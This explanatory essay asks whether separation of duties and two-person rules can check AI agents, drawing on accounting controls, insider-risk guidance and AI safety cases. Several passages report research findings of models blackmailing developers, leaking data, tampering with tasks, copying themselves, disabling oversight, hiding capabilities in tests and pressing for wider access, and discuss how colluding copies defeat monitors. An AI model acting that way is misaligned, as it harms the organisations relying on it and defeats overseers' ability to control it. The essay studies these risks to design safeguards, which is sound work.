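# Separation of Duties and Two-Person Rules as Precedents for Checking AI Systems

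## What separation of duties and two-person rules are

Separation of duties divides a task among several people so that no one person can both commit a wrong and conceal it. A two-person rule requires two authorized people to be present or act together before a sensitive action can happen. Banks, armies and accountants use versions of these checks because they have to give power to people whose loyalty they cannot verify. Organizations now give some of the same power to AI systems, which may have goals that nobody intended or noticed, so these checks are an obvious place to look for precedents.

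The two-person rule is older than the Cold War launch keys with which it is popularly associated. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, describes its use in 1855, when the South-Eastern Railway carried gold from London toward Paris in safes with two locks. The railway kept one key in London and the other at the port of Folkestone, so that nobody on the train could open the safes. Someone on the train opened them anyway, because a career criminal had obtained a wax impression of one key from a railway insider and made an impression of the other himself after finding it in an unlocked cupboard. The locks worked, but the railway had wrongly assumed that keeping the keys in two towns meant that two people would be needed to open a safe.

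### Dividing a task, duplicating a judgment, looking back

The vocabulary is inconsistent, partly because accountants, soldiers and programmers each named these practices separately. Accountants usually call separation of duties "segregation of duties." The Office of the Minnesota State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* (2025) states that the aim is to keep anyone's job from allowing them both to do something irregular and to hide it. NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies the same idea to computer access. No user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone, so the person who authorizes a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it.

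Dual control, the financial form of the two-person rule, requires two people to complete a single act together, each supplying a key, a code or an approval. BankersOnline's *Defining Internal Controls* gives the example of a vault that opens only with a key and a combination, each held by a different employee. It also warns that bankers often confuse dual control with separation of duties. Under separation of duties, people do different parts of the work, and each part leaves traces for the others to find.

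Maker-checker, common in bank software, has features of both separation of duties and two-person rules. One employee (the maker) enters a payment and a second (the checker) confirms it. The work has two steps, but the second mostly repeats a judgment the maker has already made. Multi-party authorization is the general computer-enforced version, in which the software holds an action until, say, two of five named approvers agree to it.

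The strictest definition comes from the military side. NIST's glossary entry for *two-person control* requires at least two authorized people to keep the material under continuous surveillance, and each of them must be "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures." Someone who countersigns a form without understanding it does not meet that condition. In the computing version of the rule that NIST describes, any authorized user may start the operation and any different authorized user may complete it. Software can check that the two users are different by comparing their login names, but it has no comparable way to check that each can detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure.

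An auditor examines work after someone has done it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) writes the rules that federal agencies follow to guard against error and fraud. Its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, distinguishes preventive controls, which stop an unwanted event before it occurs, from detective controls, which discover it afterwards so that someone can correct it. Audit is a detective control, and detective controls work better the sooner the correction follows. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first. For payments, this order is partly a matter of cost, because an agency may still recover the money after an auditor finds a bad payment, but a missile launch cannot be undone.

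### One invoice, four functions

Accountants commonly sort the duties that need separating into four functions: authorization, custody, recording and reconciliation. The Office of the Washington State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a guide for local governments, illustrates them with four employees who handle a town's incoming cash. The same functions apply to outgoing payments. Suppose a town receives an invoice for the $8,000 it owes a supplier for road salt.

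A manager compares the invoice with the order and approves it (authorization). A bookkeeper enters the debt, and later the payment, in the ledger (recording). A treasurer, who controls the bank account, sends the $8,000 (custody). At the end of the month a fourth employee compares the bank statement with the ledger and the paperwork (reconciliation).

Suppose one of the four is dishonest. A treasurer who only has custody of the money could send the $8,000 to a private account, but the bank statement would list the wrong payee and the salt company would still expect to be paid. A bookkeeper who only records transactions could falsify the ledger, and a reconciler could overlook a theft, but neither could take the money.

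Separating authorization from the other duties is not always enough. A manager can approve a fake invoice from a company that the manager secretly owns, and everyone downstream will then process it correctly, so the ledger and the bank statement will agree. Stopping this takes evidence from outside the manager's control, such as a delivery note signed by whoever unloaded the goods. *Larger governments struggle with segregating duties, too*, from the Office of the Washington State Auditor, explains that departments that order goods, receive them and approve the payment are not independent, even if a separate finance office exists. Dividing duties protects a town only if each person sees some evidence that did not come through the person under scrutiny, whether there are four duties or some other number.

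With two functions, the dishonest clerk does a good deal better.

| Functions the clerk holds | What the clerk can do | Who can still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Custody and recording | Send the $8,000 to a private account and enter it as a payment to the salt company | A reconciler who reads the payee as well as the amount |
| Custody and reconciliation | Send the money to a private account and certify that the books match | The salt company, when it complains |
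| Authorization and custody | Approve an invented invoice and pay it | Anyone who asks where the salt is |
| Authorization and recording | Approve an invented invoice and book it as an ordinary purchase | A treasurer who questions the new payee |
| Authorization and reconciliation | Approve an invented invoice and vouch for the payment at month's end | A bookkeeper or treasurer who wants to see a delivery note |
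| Recording and reconciliation | Take nothing, but hide what someone else takes | Anyone else who compares the bank statement with the invoices |

In several of these rows, the second function only lets a person hide a theft that the first already makes possible. The Office of the Washington State Auditor describes the same effect at the cash desk, where a cashier who can also adjust customers' accounts can pocket a payment and reduce the customer's balance to match.

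A clerk with all four functions can invent a supplier, approve the bill, pay it, book it and certify the books. The internal records then all agree, because one person wrote them. Only someone outside the clerk's control can discover the fraud, such as an auditor who telephones the supplier or a colleague who covers the desk for a week. This is why the Washington guide recommends that finance staff take compulsory holidays and that someone else do their work while they are away.

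GAO concedes that separation of duties cannot absolutely prevent fraud, because two employees may collude. Two-person rules can also fail through coercion. Pedersen recounts the 1983 robbery of the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport, where two guards each knew part of the vault combination. An insider told the robbers which guards these were, and the robbers poured a flammable liquid over both, got the vault open and left with three tons of gold.

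### An AI agent in the clerk's place

An AI agent, meaning an AI system that can operate software as well as produce text, could take over the clerk's job. The convenient setup connects the agent to the invoice inbox, the accounting software and the bank's payment interface, and lets it close the books each month. The agent would then be in the same position as the clerk with all four functions.

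For an AI agent that handles the accounts, theft for gain may be the least likely failure. An outsider might plant text in an invoice that leads the agent to change the supplier's bank details. Or training might have rewarded balanced books so heavily that the agent enters a false adjustment whenever it finds a mismatch. The second case involves both a wrong and its concealment, but no greed. Separation of duties still applies because it doesn't depend on the clerk's motives, and GAO presents it as a remedy for error and misuse as well as fraud.

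In practice, separating the agent's duties means restricting its credentials. The agent may write to the ledger but not send money; a treasurer sends the money; someone else reconciles the ledger against a bank statement that the agent cannot edit. This is ordinary good practice, but the existing rules do not settle whether duties are still separated when AI systems fill two of the four roles. GAO's definition divides duties "among different people," and the Green Book states that "People are what make internal control work." A passage on information technology groups AI software with search engines, as a source of information that may be incomplete or wrong, although an agent with payment credentials is much more like an employee. A footnote says managers should control the risks in the software's data.

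Computing has a broader version of the principle. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than a mechanism that needs one. They credited the observation to Roger Needham, who had made it in 1973, and gave safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons as examples. They reasoned that the owner can keep the two keys apart and make "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals" responsible for them, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock.

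That list includes programs, so even in 1975 the second party whose agreement a check requires did not have to be human. But the argument requires the programs to be distinct, and another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles gives a reason to be careful about that. They advised designers to minimize the mechanisms that users share, because anything shared is a possible channel between them. Two agents running on the same model under different login names would pass a computer's test for "different users," but they would share nearly everything that determines how they behave.

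Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of relying on records instead of prevention, since a clever attacker can alter the records. An AI agent that writes its own activity log poses the same problem. NIST's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, addresses this problem with another separation of duties, under which the staff who administer access should not also administer audit.

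### Why loyalty is the thing nobody can check

A town hiring a treasurer can check a candidate's references, debts and criminal record, but these are evidence about the past, mostly from times when the candidate was not alone with the town's money. The Office of the Washington State Auditor's *Trust is not an internal control; segregating duties is* describes the usual result of relying on such checks alone, an employee who stole for years undetected. Better vetting helps, but Pedersen points out that somebody then has to vet the vetter. This regress has no natural end, so at some point the organization has to give access to someone it cannot fully vouch for.

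The gap is different for AI systems. Developers can run a system through far more trials than an employer could arrange for a job candidate, and they can partly examine its internal workings. But a system that behaves as intended only in situations resembling the tests can have the same good test record as one that behaves as intended everywhere. The first system is misaligned, meaning that its goals or behavior differ from what its developers and users intend. For whoever grants access, it poses the same practical problem as a disloyal employee with a clean file, though the system need not resent anyone or plan anything.

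A check can reduce risk even when nobody knows who is loyal. Let *p* be the chance that the doer attempts something harmful, and let *q* be the chance that the checker lets such an attempt through. The harm happens with probability *p* × *q*. Nobody knows *p* for an AI system, but if *q* is one in ten, the check cuts the risk tenfold whether *p* is one in twenty or one in a million. Such a check is a hedge against undetected misalignment because it prevents more harm the more likely an attempt is, and nobody has to measure that likelihood first.

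The value of *q* has to reflect how often the checker misses harm that the doer may be trying to hide. An organization that estimates it from honest typing errors will probably get a number that is too low. *q* also depends on what the two parties have in common. If whatever made the doer go wrong has also made the checker go wrong, *q* approaches one and the second approval adds almost no protection. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once.

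Two-person rules also have drawbacks, most obviously delay. The same NIST catalogue, in the passage that G5 Cyber Security's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces, tells organizations to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals when someone must respond immediately. It also suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

How much protection these rules provide depends on the AI system's role. When it prepares a payment for a person to approve, the protection depends on whether that person can recognize a bad payment. When it reviews people's work, it cannot steal anything alone, but it can approve someone else's theft or block honest work. When AI systems fill both roles, the check relies on one system to catch another, and either collusion or a common-mode failure could make it ineffective while every approval still appears in the log.

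Organizations designed all of these checks for people, who get nervous, hold grudges, fear prison and mostly think independently of their colleagues. The question is which features of the checks still work when the one doing the task, the one checking it, or both may be a misaligned AI system and nobody can tell.

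## The case that these checks carry over to AI systems

Separation of duties and two-person rules limit what anyone can do alone, whatever their motives. This makes them valuable for checking AI systems, because nobody understands the goals of these systems well and the checks work without that understanding.

### A limit on actions needs no theory of motive

The argument can be stated mathematically. Let *A* be the set of everything an agent can do with its own credentials, counting a long series of small steps as one item, and let *h*(*a*) be the harm that item *a* would do. The harm the agent does alone cannot exceed the largest value of *h*(*a*) in *A*. The agent's goals may affect which item it picks, but they don't change this maximum. Separation of duties lowers the maximum by giving someone else the credentials for part of the work, and a two-person rule lowers it by requiring a second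 party for the worst actions.

A town can limit the damage an AI bookkeeping agent could do without first deciding whether the agent is misaligned, hijacked by an outsider, or bad at arithmetic. An agent that controls the town's bank account can lose the whole balance, but one that can pay out at most $10,000 a month can misdirect only that much each month, and one that can only write to the ledger can falsify it but can't send money. A background check, by contrast, requires the investigator to know what to look for. Investigators ask people about debts because debts leave them open to pressure, and nobody has an equally good idea of what to ask about a model.

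The limit depends on an accurate list of what the agent can do. An agent might find a flaw in the software that enforces its permissions. Martin and Mercer (2025) suggest in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* that an agent might also persuade a manager to widen its access by claiming that it cannot do its job otherwise. Paul Martin used to run the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer studies AI agents at the Alan Turing Institute. They warn that access controls are "never watertight" and that a determined insider can usually get around them.

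So the argument depends on what an agent can do rather than on its motives. This is usually an improvement, because a developer can test an agent's capabilities by instructing it to break out of a copy of the system and watching how far it gets.

### Access is what makes an insider dangerous

An AI agent with a login can meet one of computer security's existing definitions of an insider. NIST's glossary entry for *insider* includes "an entity inside the security perimeter" that has permission to use a system and uses it in a way that whoever gave the permission did not approve. The same entry also has a definition that begins "Any person," so NIST's definitions differ on whether an insider must be a person.

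NIST's definition of *insider threat* does not require intent either. It covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly," including when an employee exposes a secret by mistake. Anyone can therefore apply it to an AI system without settling whether a model intends anything.

An agent with too much access can do serious damage even if it has no bad goal of its own. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives an example. An organization gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments.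 The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action in them.

In another of the guidance's examples, an agent that installs software updates has write access to nearly everything. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. A third agent, told to keep a server running as much as possible, turns off security updates because they require restarts. The causes in the three examples are an outside attacker, a dishonest colleague and a badly specified goal. Tighter permissions would have helped in every case, and nobody would have needed to predict the cause to set them.

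ASD's ACSC recommends separation of duties for agents by name. Developers should define roles such as "Orchestrator," "Reader" and "Actuator," with clear boundaries between them, and give each agent its own cryptographic identity. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete a log. The system's designers or operators, and never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. For actions with moderate stakes the guidance accepts approval by several agents, and for high stakes it adds a human. (Whether several agents amount to several parties is a separate problem.)

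The guidance also calls for regular tests of whether agents can get past their safeguards. The structural argument relies on these capability tests, but the same agencies acknowledge that some AI systems have hidden their true capabilities. If an agent holds back during a test, *A* will look smaller than it is.

### Insider programs that cover only people

In June 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, applied the insider argument to US national security. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces the official definitions of insider risk to two elements: authorized access to information, networks, personnel or other important assets, and actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not.

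The element of access is easy to establish. The US Department of War has put AI models on its classified networks. More than 1.3 million people have used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and staff can build agents there that may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Pistillo and colleagues add that access can include a "special understanding" of an organization, such as knowing where its defenses are weak. The National Security Agency reportedly uses AI models to scan for such weaknesses.

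For harmful actions they rely mostly on experiments. They take behavior that researchers have seen in models and match it to the government's own categories of insider harm:

| What a model did in research settings | What it could amount to in a government agency |
|---|---|
| Covertly reported information without telling its developer or user | A leak |
| Blackmailed its developers or users | Unauthorized disclosure, specifically a leak |
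| Tampered with a task or system | Sabotage or a cyber threat |
| Tried to copy itself elsewhere | Unauthorized disclosure, a cyber threat or theft |

The case for these checks also includes ordinary mistakes, such as a model accidentally exposing classified material, which officials call a spill. In experiments, models have also covertly gained access to restricted tools, lied about their actions and tried to disable oversight. Such behavior would make an AI insider more harmful or harder to catch.

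Pistillo and colleagues conclude from this that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This is persuasive as a claim about damage, because a leaked document does the same harm whoever leaked it. It is weaker as a claim about likelihood. They concede that behavior in adversarial tests does not necessarily carry over to deployment, although they point to occasional anomalies outside the laboratory. Similar damage also does not imply similar precautions. Arson and bad wiring can both burn down a warehouse, but a night watchman only helps much against arson. In their conclusion, they go further and call the models themselves functionally indistinguishable from human personnel. Their evidence does not show this, and the rest of their argument does not depend on it.

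They point out that most US insider-risk frameworks refer to "a person" or to "personnel," and so may not cover AI models. They suggest that AI models could therefore pose a higher risk than people, whom detection programs already cover. Some recent official attention has gone to people who misuse AI, whereas the memo is about AI models that misuse their own access. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA updated its insider threat guide in 2026, it described the new AI material as covering AI used to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

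Changing "person" to "entity" would fix the definitions but not the programs, which consist of procedures for people: common standards for granting clearances, continuous vetting, early intervention with troubled employees, and monitoring of activity on classified networks. Pistillo and colleagues propose three measures for AI models:

1. Test each model adversarially in the circumstances in which an agency will use it, to learn both what it could do with its access and what it tends to do.
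2. Monitor it continuously once it is in use, and report and block misaligned actions promptly.
3. Adopt control measures and keep strengthening them, so that a model that evades both testing and monitoring still cannot do harm, even if it tries.

They also want agencies to define in advance what behavior disqualifies a model from access, and to have procedures for containing the model and revoking its permissions. They do not name separation of duties or two-person rules, but these would fit most naturally under the control measures. The structural argument also matters most for control measures, because they are meant for a model whose misalignment nobody has noticed.

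### Replacing "person" with "entity"

Martin and Mercer compare AI systems with human insiders in more detail. They define a human insider as "a person who betrays trust" through conduct that could do harm, where trusting someone means giving them access to things of value. They argue that the definition also applies to AI if "person" is replaced with "entity." They then describe both human and AI insiders by five characteristics.

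| Characteristic | Human insider | AI insider |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Knows that the action is illicit, or does harm unwittingly | Acts harmfully because of its design or instructions, or in a way nobody foresaw |
| External influence | Acts alone, or under the direction or coercion of, say, a foreign state | May likewise be open to manipulation or direction by an outsider |
| Covertness | Acts openly, or hides so well that nobody ever finds out | May hide better, being fast and perhaps trained on every known insider case |
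| Timing | Usually turns after joining, and less often joins with hostile plans | Has the harmful tendency on arrival, or acquires it through new data, edited prompts or interference |
| Access | Tends to collect permissions over the years | Tends to have broad access because its job is to process a lot of data |

Structural checks act directly on access. They can also reduce covertness, because an insider who controls only part of a process leaves traces in the parts that others control. Intentionality, external influence and timing mostly affect how likely an attempt is, and limits on access work regardless of that likelihood. Timing is also why vetting an AI system before use is not enough. A system can pass every test in March and behave differently in June because someone has edited its prompts, but the edit does not give it a bank credential it lacked.

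RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from January 2025, predicted that AI insiders would be harder to find than human ones. By October the same two writers were more cautious, saying only that an AI insider might be harder to detect.

Their model of personnel security has three categories of protection. One category, pre-trust measures, applies before an organization grants access. For a job applicant, these measures include checks on identity, criminal records and work history. For an AI system, the counterparts are tests of its honesty and reliability, information about its origin and training data, and its model card. The authors compare the model card, a document in which the developer describes the model, to a CV. They imagine that a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could one day keep something like criminal records for AI systems.

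In-trust measures apply once the person or system has access. Organizations watch for unusual behavior on their networks and give staff a confidential way to report worries about a colleague. Martin and Mercer suggest monitoring AI systems in a similar way and using models from different vendors to check one another, as colleagues do.

Foundations are the governance and culture that support everything else, and the paper gives no specific AI counterpart for them. ASD's ACSC comes closer by telling organizations to set out in policy who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. Someone needs the authority to refuse when an agent, or a busy manager on its behalf, asks for more access.

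Martin and Mercer concede that none of the usual pre-employment checks maps directly onto an AI system, and that "benign intentions," one of their four criteria for judging whether a person is trustworthy, is hard to apply to one. They call the evidence on both human and AI insiders weak, and an earlier version of the paper, *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), called it "flimsy." The methods borrowed from personnel security have therefore not been properly tested even on people. Evaluators do have one advantage with AI systems, since they can run a great many automated tests on them very quickly. But the analogy is stronger for limits on access than for vetting, because vetting requires someone to recognize the signs of a future insider.

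### Support from people who doubt the danger

Some support comes from people who are unsure whether catastrophic misalignment is a real risk. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. Yet they want AI systems in consequential settings to follow the rule of least privilege, which gives each user only the access its task requires. They also recommend audits before and during use, live monitoring, and circuit breakers that stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. They think existing institutional controls, including financial ones, already provide several layers of protection against catastrophic misalignment.

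Narayanan and Kapoor would put the chance of a harmful attempt much lower than the Apollo researchers would, yet both groups recommend similar checks. That agreement is to be expected if the checks do not depend on a theory of motive, but it is not evidence that they work. The essay, the memo, the guidance and Martin and Mercer's article all argue from experience with people and older technology, and none measures whether dividing an AI agent's duties has prevented any harm.

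The essay's support also has limits. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, the subject of much of the Apollo memo. They consider AI easier to control partly because they expect it will not become meaningfully more capable than people using AI. If that prediction is wrong, an agent may be able to outwit or persuade the people who check it.

They are also skeptical of having a person approve every action, because such a system loses most of the benefit of automation. Either the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them, or a less safe competitor wins. A two-person rule can avoid some of this problem by covering only a few dangerous actions. ASD's ACSC takes this approach. It reserves human approval for actions that have a high impact or where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records.

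Even so, the six agencies do not consider their recommendations enough to make sensitive work safe. They acknowledge that governance mechanisms for human actors "do not always translate effectively" to AI agents, and for now they advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice would rule out much of the access that Pistillo and colleagues describe.

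## The case that these checks depend on human traits

Nearly everything organizations know about two-person rules and separation of duties comes from people checking people. Critics of the analogy with AI think that the people supplied much of the protection and that the procedure gets too much of the credit. Set out in steps, their argument is this:

1. The two parties to a check are separate minds with separate interests, so whatever leads one of them astray usually leaves the other alone.
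2. An employer or a court can punish either of them.
3. Each has a conscience and may refuse to go along.
4. They work at about the same speed and understand each other's work.
5. Much of the protection that organizations have had from these checks came from those four traits.
6. An AI system may lack one or more of them.
7. So when an AI system takes over one of the roles, whatever part of the check rested on the missing trait fails, even though the procedure looks the same.

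Legal scholars mostly argue for the premise about punishment, while people who worry about coups mostly argue for the one about conscience. Safety engineers mostly argue for the premises about separate minds and speed. The fifth premise gets less attention, although the conclusion depends on it.

### What a good record measures

Some checks make a harmful act impossible for one party alone, but many depend on a second party who might let it through. The chance of harm is then *p* × *q*, where *p* is the chance that someone attempts the act and *q* is the chance that the checker lets it through. An organization can estimate only this product from its record of losses, not *p* or *q* separately.

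Suppose two banks use dual control on their vaults, and each vault has a theft about once in 10,000 years. At the first bank, clerks attempt a theft in one year out of ten, and the second keyholder lets one attempt in a thousand through. At the second bank, clerks attempt a theft in one year out of a thousand, and the second keyholder lets one attempt in ten through. Both banks now give the first key to an AI agent that attempts something harmful in one year out of ten. The first bank still suffers a loss about once in 10,000 years, but the second now suffers one about once in 100 years, a hundredfold increase that it could not have predicted from its records.

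Conscience and fear of punishment keep *p* low, and they also lower *q* by making the checker harder to recruit. Nobody knows which of the two banks most organizations resemble. Martin and Mercer favor the analogy but call the evidence on insiders weak. They point out that we have more than a century of research on human behavior and no comparable science of the psychology of AI systems. CREST's *Ten top tips on insider risk*, a digest of Martin's textbook, treats human behavior as central to the problem.

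### Two minds, two interests

A manager who wants a treasurer to pay an invented supplier has to offer the treasurer something, and risks being refused and reported to the police just for asking. Two AI agents with the same unintended goal would not need to bargain with each other.

It is not obvious how to count AI systems for a two-person rule. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability, argues that the law will need to hold AI agents themselves accountable, and that this requires sorting AI systems into discrete agents with stable, coherent goals. A manager and a treasurer need no such sorting because they are already two separate people. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simpler problem, which is that agents that can approve one another's requests may in effect be approving their own.

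Martin and Mercer also mention that people, unlike AI systems, depend on relationships with other people for their wellbeing and even their survival. This difference doesn't clearly favor either side, because a bookkeeper who stays honest for fear of shame may also cover for a friend.

### Agents with nothing to lose

The legal scholar Noam Kolt makes the fullest case about punishment in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which examines the tools that law and economics offer for controlling someone who acts on another's behalf: incentives, monitoring and enforcement. These tools were developed for human agents, and Kolt finds no simple equivalent for AI. A fine deters people who want money and prison deters people who want freedom, but AI agents don't value either by default.

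A developer could try to give an AI agent the missing motives. Kolt warns that this could backfire, since an agent that values money has a conflict of interest with its user, and one that values its freedom has a reason to resist shutdown. Incentives may also address the wrong problem. Kolt observes that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence on an unfamiliar task, and threats don't make them more competent.

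Other legal writers disagree about whether sanctions could work. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) doubts that sanctions would deter AI agents, and adds that disabling an agent more capable than people may become impossible in practice. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) is more hopeful, and describes a registration system in which an offending agent loses its registration and other agents refuse to deal with it. The system's weak point is cloning, because a sanctioned operator might start a "new" agent.

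Martin and Mercer list accountability as one way AI systems may differ from people, and say it is unclear whether an AI system could be accountable in any meaningful sense. As an AI counterpart to deterring human insiders, they propose deterring outsiders who might tamper with the system, rather than deterring the system itself.

The people who deploy an agent can still lose their jobs or be taken to court. Those risks give them a reason to choose and supervise the agent carefully, but affect the agent's behavior only through the safeguards they build and the problems they notice.

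### Soldiers who refuse orders

Two-person rules also guard against a bad order from above if someone is willing to disobey it. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by the research group Forethought, gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when various commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Forethought thinks this probably prevented something worse. *AI-enabled coups*, a forum summary of a report on how a small group could seize power, says that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers. AI systems loyal to one person would remove that dependence.

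Law and military practice rely on this willingness to refuse. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often expect subordinates to question or even override illegal orders, such as a command to harm civilians. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, who write that the law of agency assumes an agent has an independent duty to obey the law.

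O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to give AI agents a similar duty to reject illegal actions, even when those actions would benefit their users. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* likewise holds that AI systems are not moral agents but that designers can make them refuse certain commands. *Superintelligence and Law* goes further, arguing that an AI agent that accepted the law from within would comply even without sanctions. If developers could build such an agent, its compliance would make up for much of the missing conscience and threat of punishment.

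If an AI system is misaligned, its training has failed somewhere, so its trained refusals are also in doubt. Human consciences are unreliable too, but they vary from person to person. Suppose a plot needs ten commanders, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If ten copies of one model with the same one-in-five chance replace the commanders, and all respond alike, the chance that at least one refuses stays at 20%. Real commanders influence one another and real copies receive different information, so the true gap would be smaller.

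### Keeping up with the work

A checker also has to follow what the doer is doing. Kolt expects highly capable agents to be costly to monitor, especially if they work at superhuman speed and scale, and notes that it is awkward to ask people to supervise systems designed to outperform them. Other AI agents can monitor faster than people, but they are susceptible to the same risks as the agents they monitor.

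In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that institutions have designed their checks around the ways people make mistakes. Casinos, for example, rotate dealers because dealers make more mistakes when they do one task for too long. People also tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, and they often know when they are there. Language models at the time made mistakes that were spread more evenly, and they stated them with full confidence.

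Models have improved a great deal since then, and the essay's examples, such as a chatbot recommending glue on pizza, are dated, but its argument about checkers holds up better. A reviewer who finds one bad entry in a clerk's ledger knows roughly where to look for the next, but the same instinct may mislead someone checking an AI bookkeeper. Schneier and Sanders accept that some human checks still help. They also mention a check that people would never tolerate, which is to ask the same question repeatedly in slightly different words and combine the answers.

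Martin and Mercer are less troubled by the difficulty of explaining what an AI system does. They think humans present the same difficulty, since nobody can trace a person's decision to particular neurons, and people's accounts of their own reasons may be wrong even when sincere. That is a fair point about explanations, but a bookkeeper's supervisor has usually kept books and can judge the work without knowing how the bookkeeper's brain works. Experience of the job is less useful for judging an AI system that works in ways no person would.

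### From an analogy to a safety case

The argument that human checks carry over to AI has been formally tested at least once. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It was meant to show that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One step in the argument was that people under ordinary company oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system under comparable oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause such harm.

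*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) called this step "an intuitive analogy" and criticized it on two grounds. First, ordinary oversight of people has failed badly even when no one was hiding anything. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Second, AI systems differ from employees in ways that matter for supervision: they act faster and on a larger scale, produce more than people can realistically review, and may have narrow superhuman skills that a reviewer cannot follow. Many instances may also run on the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior, which creates a risk that they all fail in the same way (common-mode failure). The check also loses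 independence if AI systems help write the software that later monitors AI.

Stephen Barrett, that review's first author, then tried with colleagues to build something better. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of their code. The paper sketches a safety case in which the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm over three months must be below 1 in 10,000. A single death, or a loss of more than $10 million, counts as unacceptable.

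They compared this safety case with guidance on human insiders from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). According to WaterISAC's *UK National Protective Security Authority* (2026), the guidance sets out the five principles behind the agency's advice. Sabotage is an important risk in both documents. But the NPSA treats capability, opportunity and motivation as necessary precursors of malign behavior, while the RobotCorp case barely covered motivation and simply assumed that the agent was misaligned.

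The comparison also exposed gaps unrelated to motive. The team had paid little attention to leaks of commercial secrets, and had not considered that the agent might influence employees or make a dishonest employee more skilled. They had left out the possibility of the agent opening RobotCorp's systems to a malicious outsider, reasoning that a separate safety case would deal with misuse. So the human guidance was useful even though one of its three precursors had no clear counterpart in the AI case. It was most useful for identifying ways that AI systems and people could do harm together.

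RobotCorp's safety case originally adopted DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on employees. Barrett and colleagues withdrew the assumption because it contained no measurable quantity, so no result could count against it, though they had not shown it to be false. They instead described an opponent that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, knows the whole review process, and can spread an attack over many small changes. The replacement checks cover every change, run on systems the agent cannot alter, use tools chosen to have different blind spots, and examine the agent's changes both individually and together.

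This design keeps the two-person rule but relies on it for less. Two people review each safety-relevant change, the reviewing engineer cannot be the one who instructed the agent, and the agent's explanation is hidden during the first reading. These rules protect reviewers from persuasion but do not help them see what they would otherwise miss, and the team accepts that a sufficiently well-disguised change would get past both people. Automated tools would then have to catch the change, or, if they failed, physical limits on the robot would have to contain it. The design has not been implemented, and there is not yet evidence that the new checks work.

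### The insider who does not fear prison

Defenders of the analogy have a good reply on punishment, since a check that stops the act itself does not depend on the person fearing the consequences. Organizations have always had to plan for insiders whom punishment does not deter, such as a fanatic or a spy who expects to escape abroad. Kolt quotes a remark by the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel that the law deters bank robbers with penalties instead of searching everyone who enters a bank. Searching everyone would be a nuisance, but it would also work on a robber who did not mind prison, as does a vault that needs two keys.

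However, the remark is about how to design a safeguard and doesn't record a case of one stopping anyone. The reply also covers only the party being checked. A guard still has to carry out the search, and fear of dismissal gives the guard a reason to do it properly and refuse bribes. If an AI system does the guard's job, the question of punishment comes up again.

A fearless insider, such as a spy, is still human in every other respect. The spy works at human speed and in ways that colleagues can mostly follow, and the colleague with the second key is a different person with a separate conscience. Such cases can show that a check survives the loss of one trait, but an AI system may lack several at once. If the checker is another copy of the system, it may lack them too.

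### Six points in dispute

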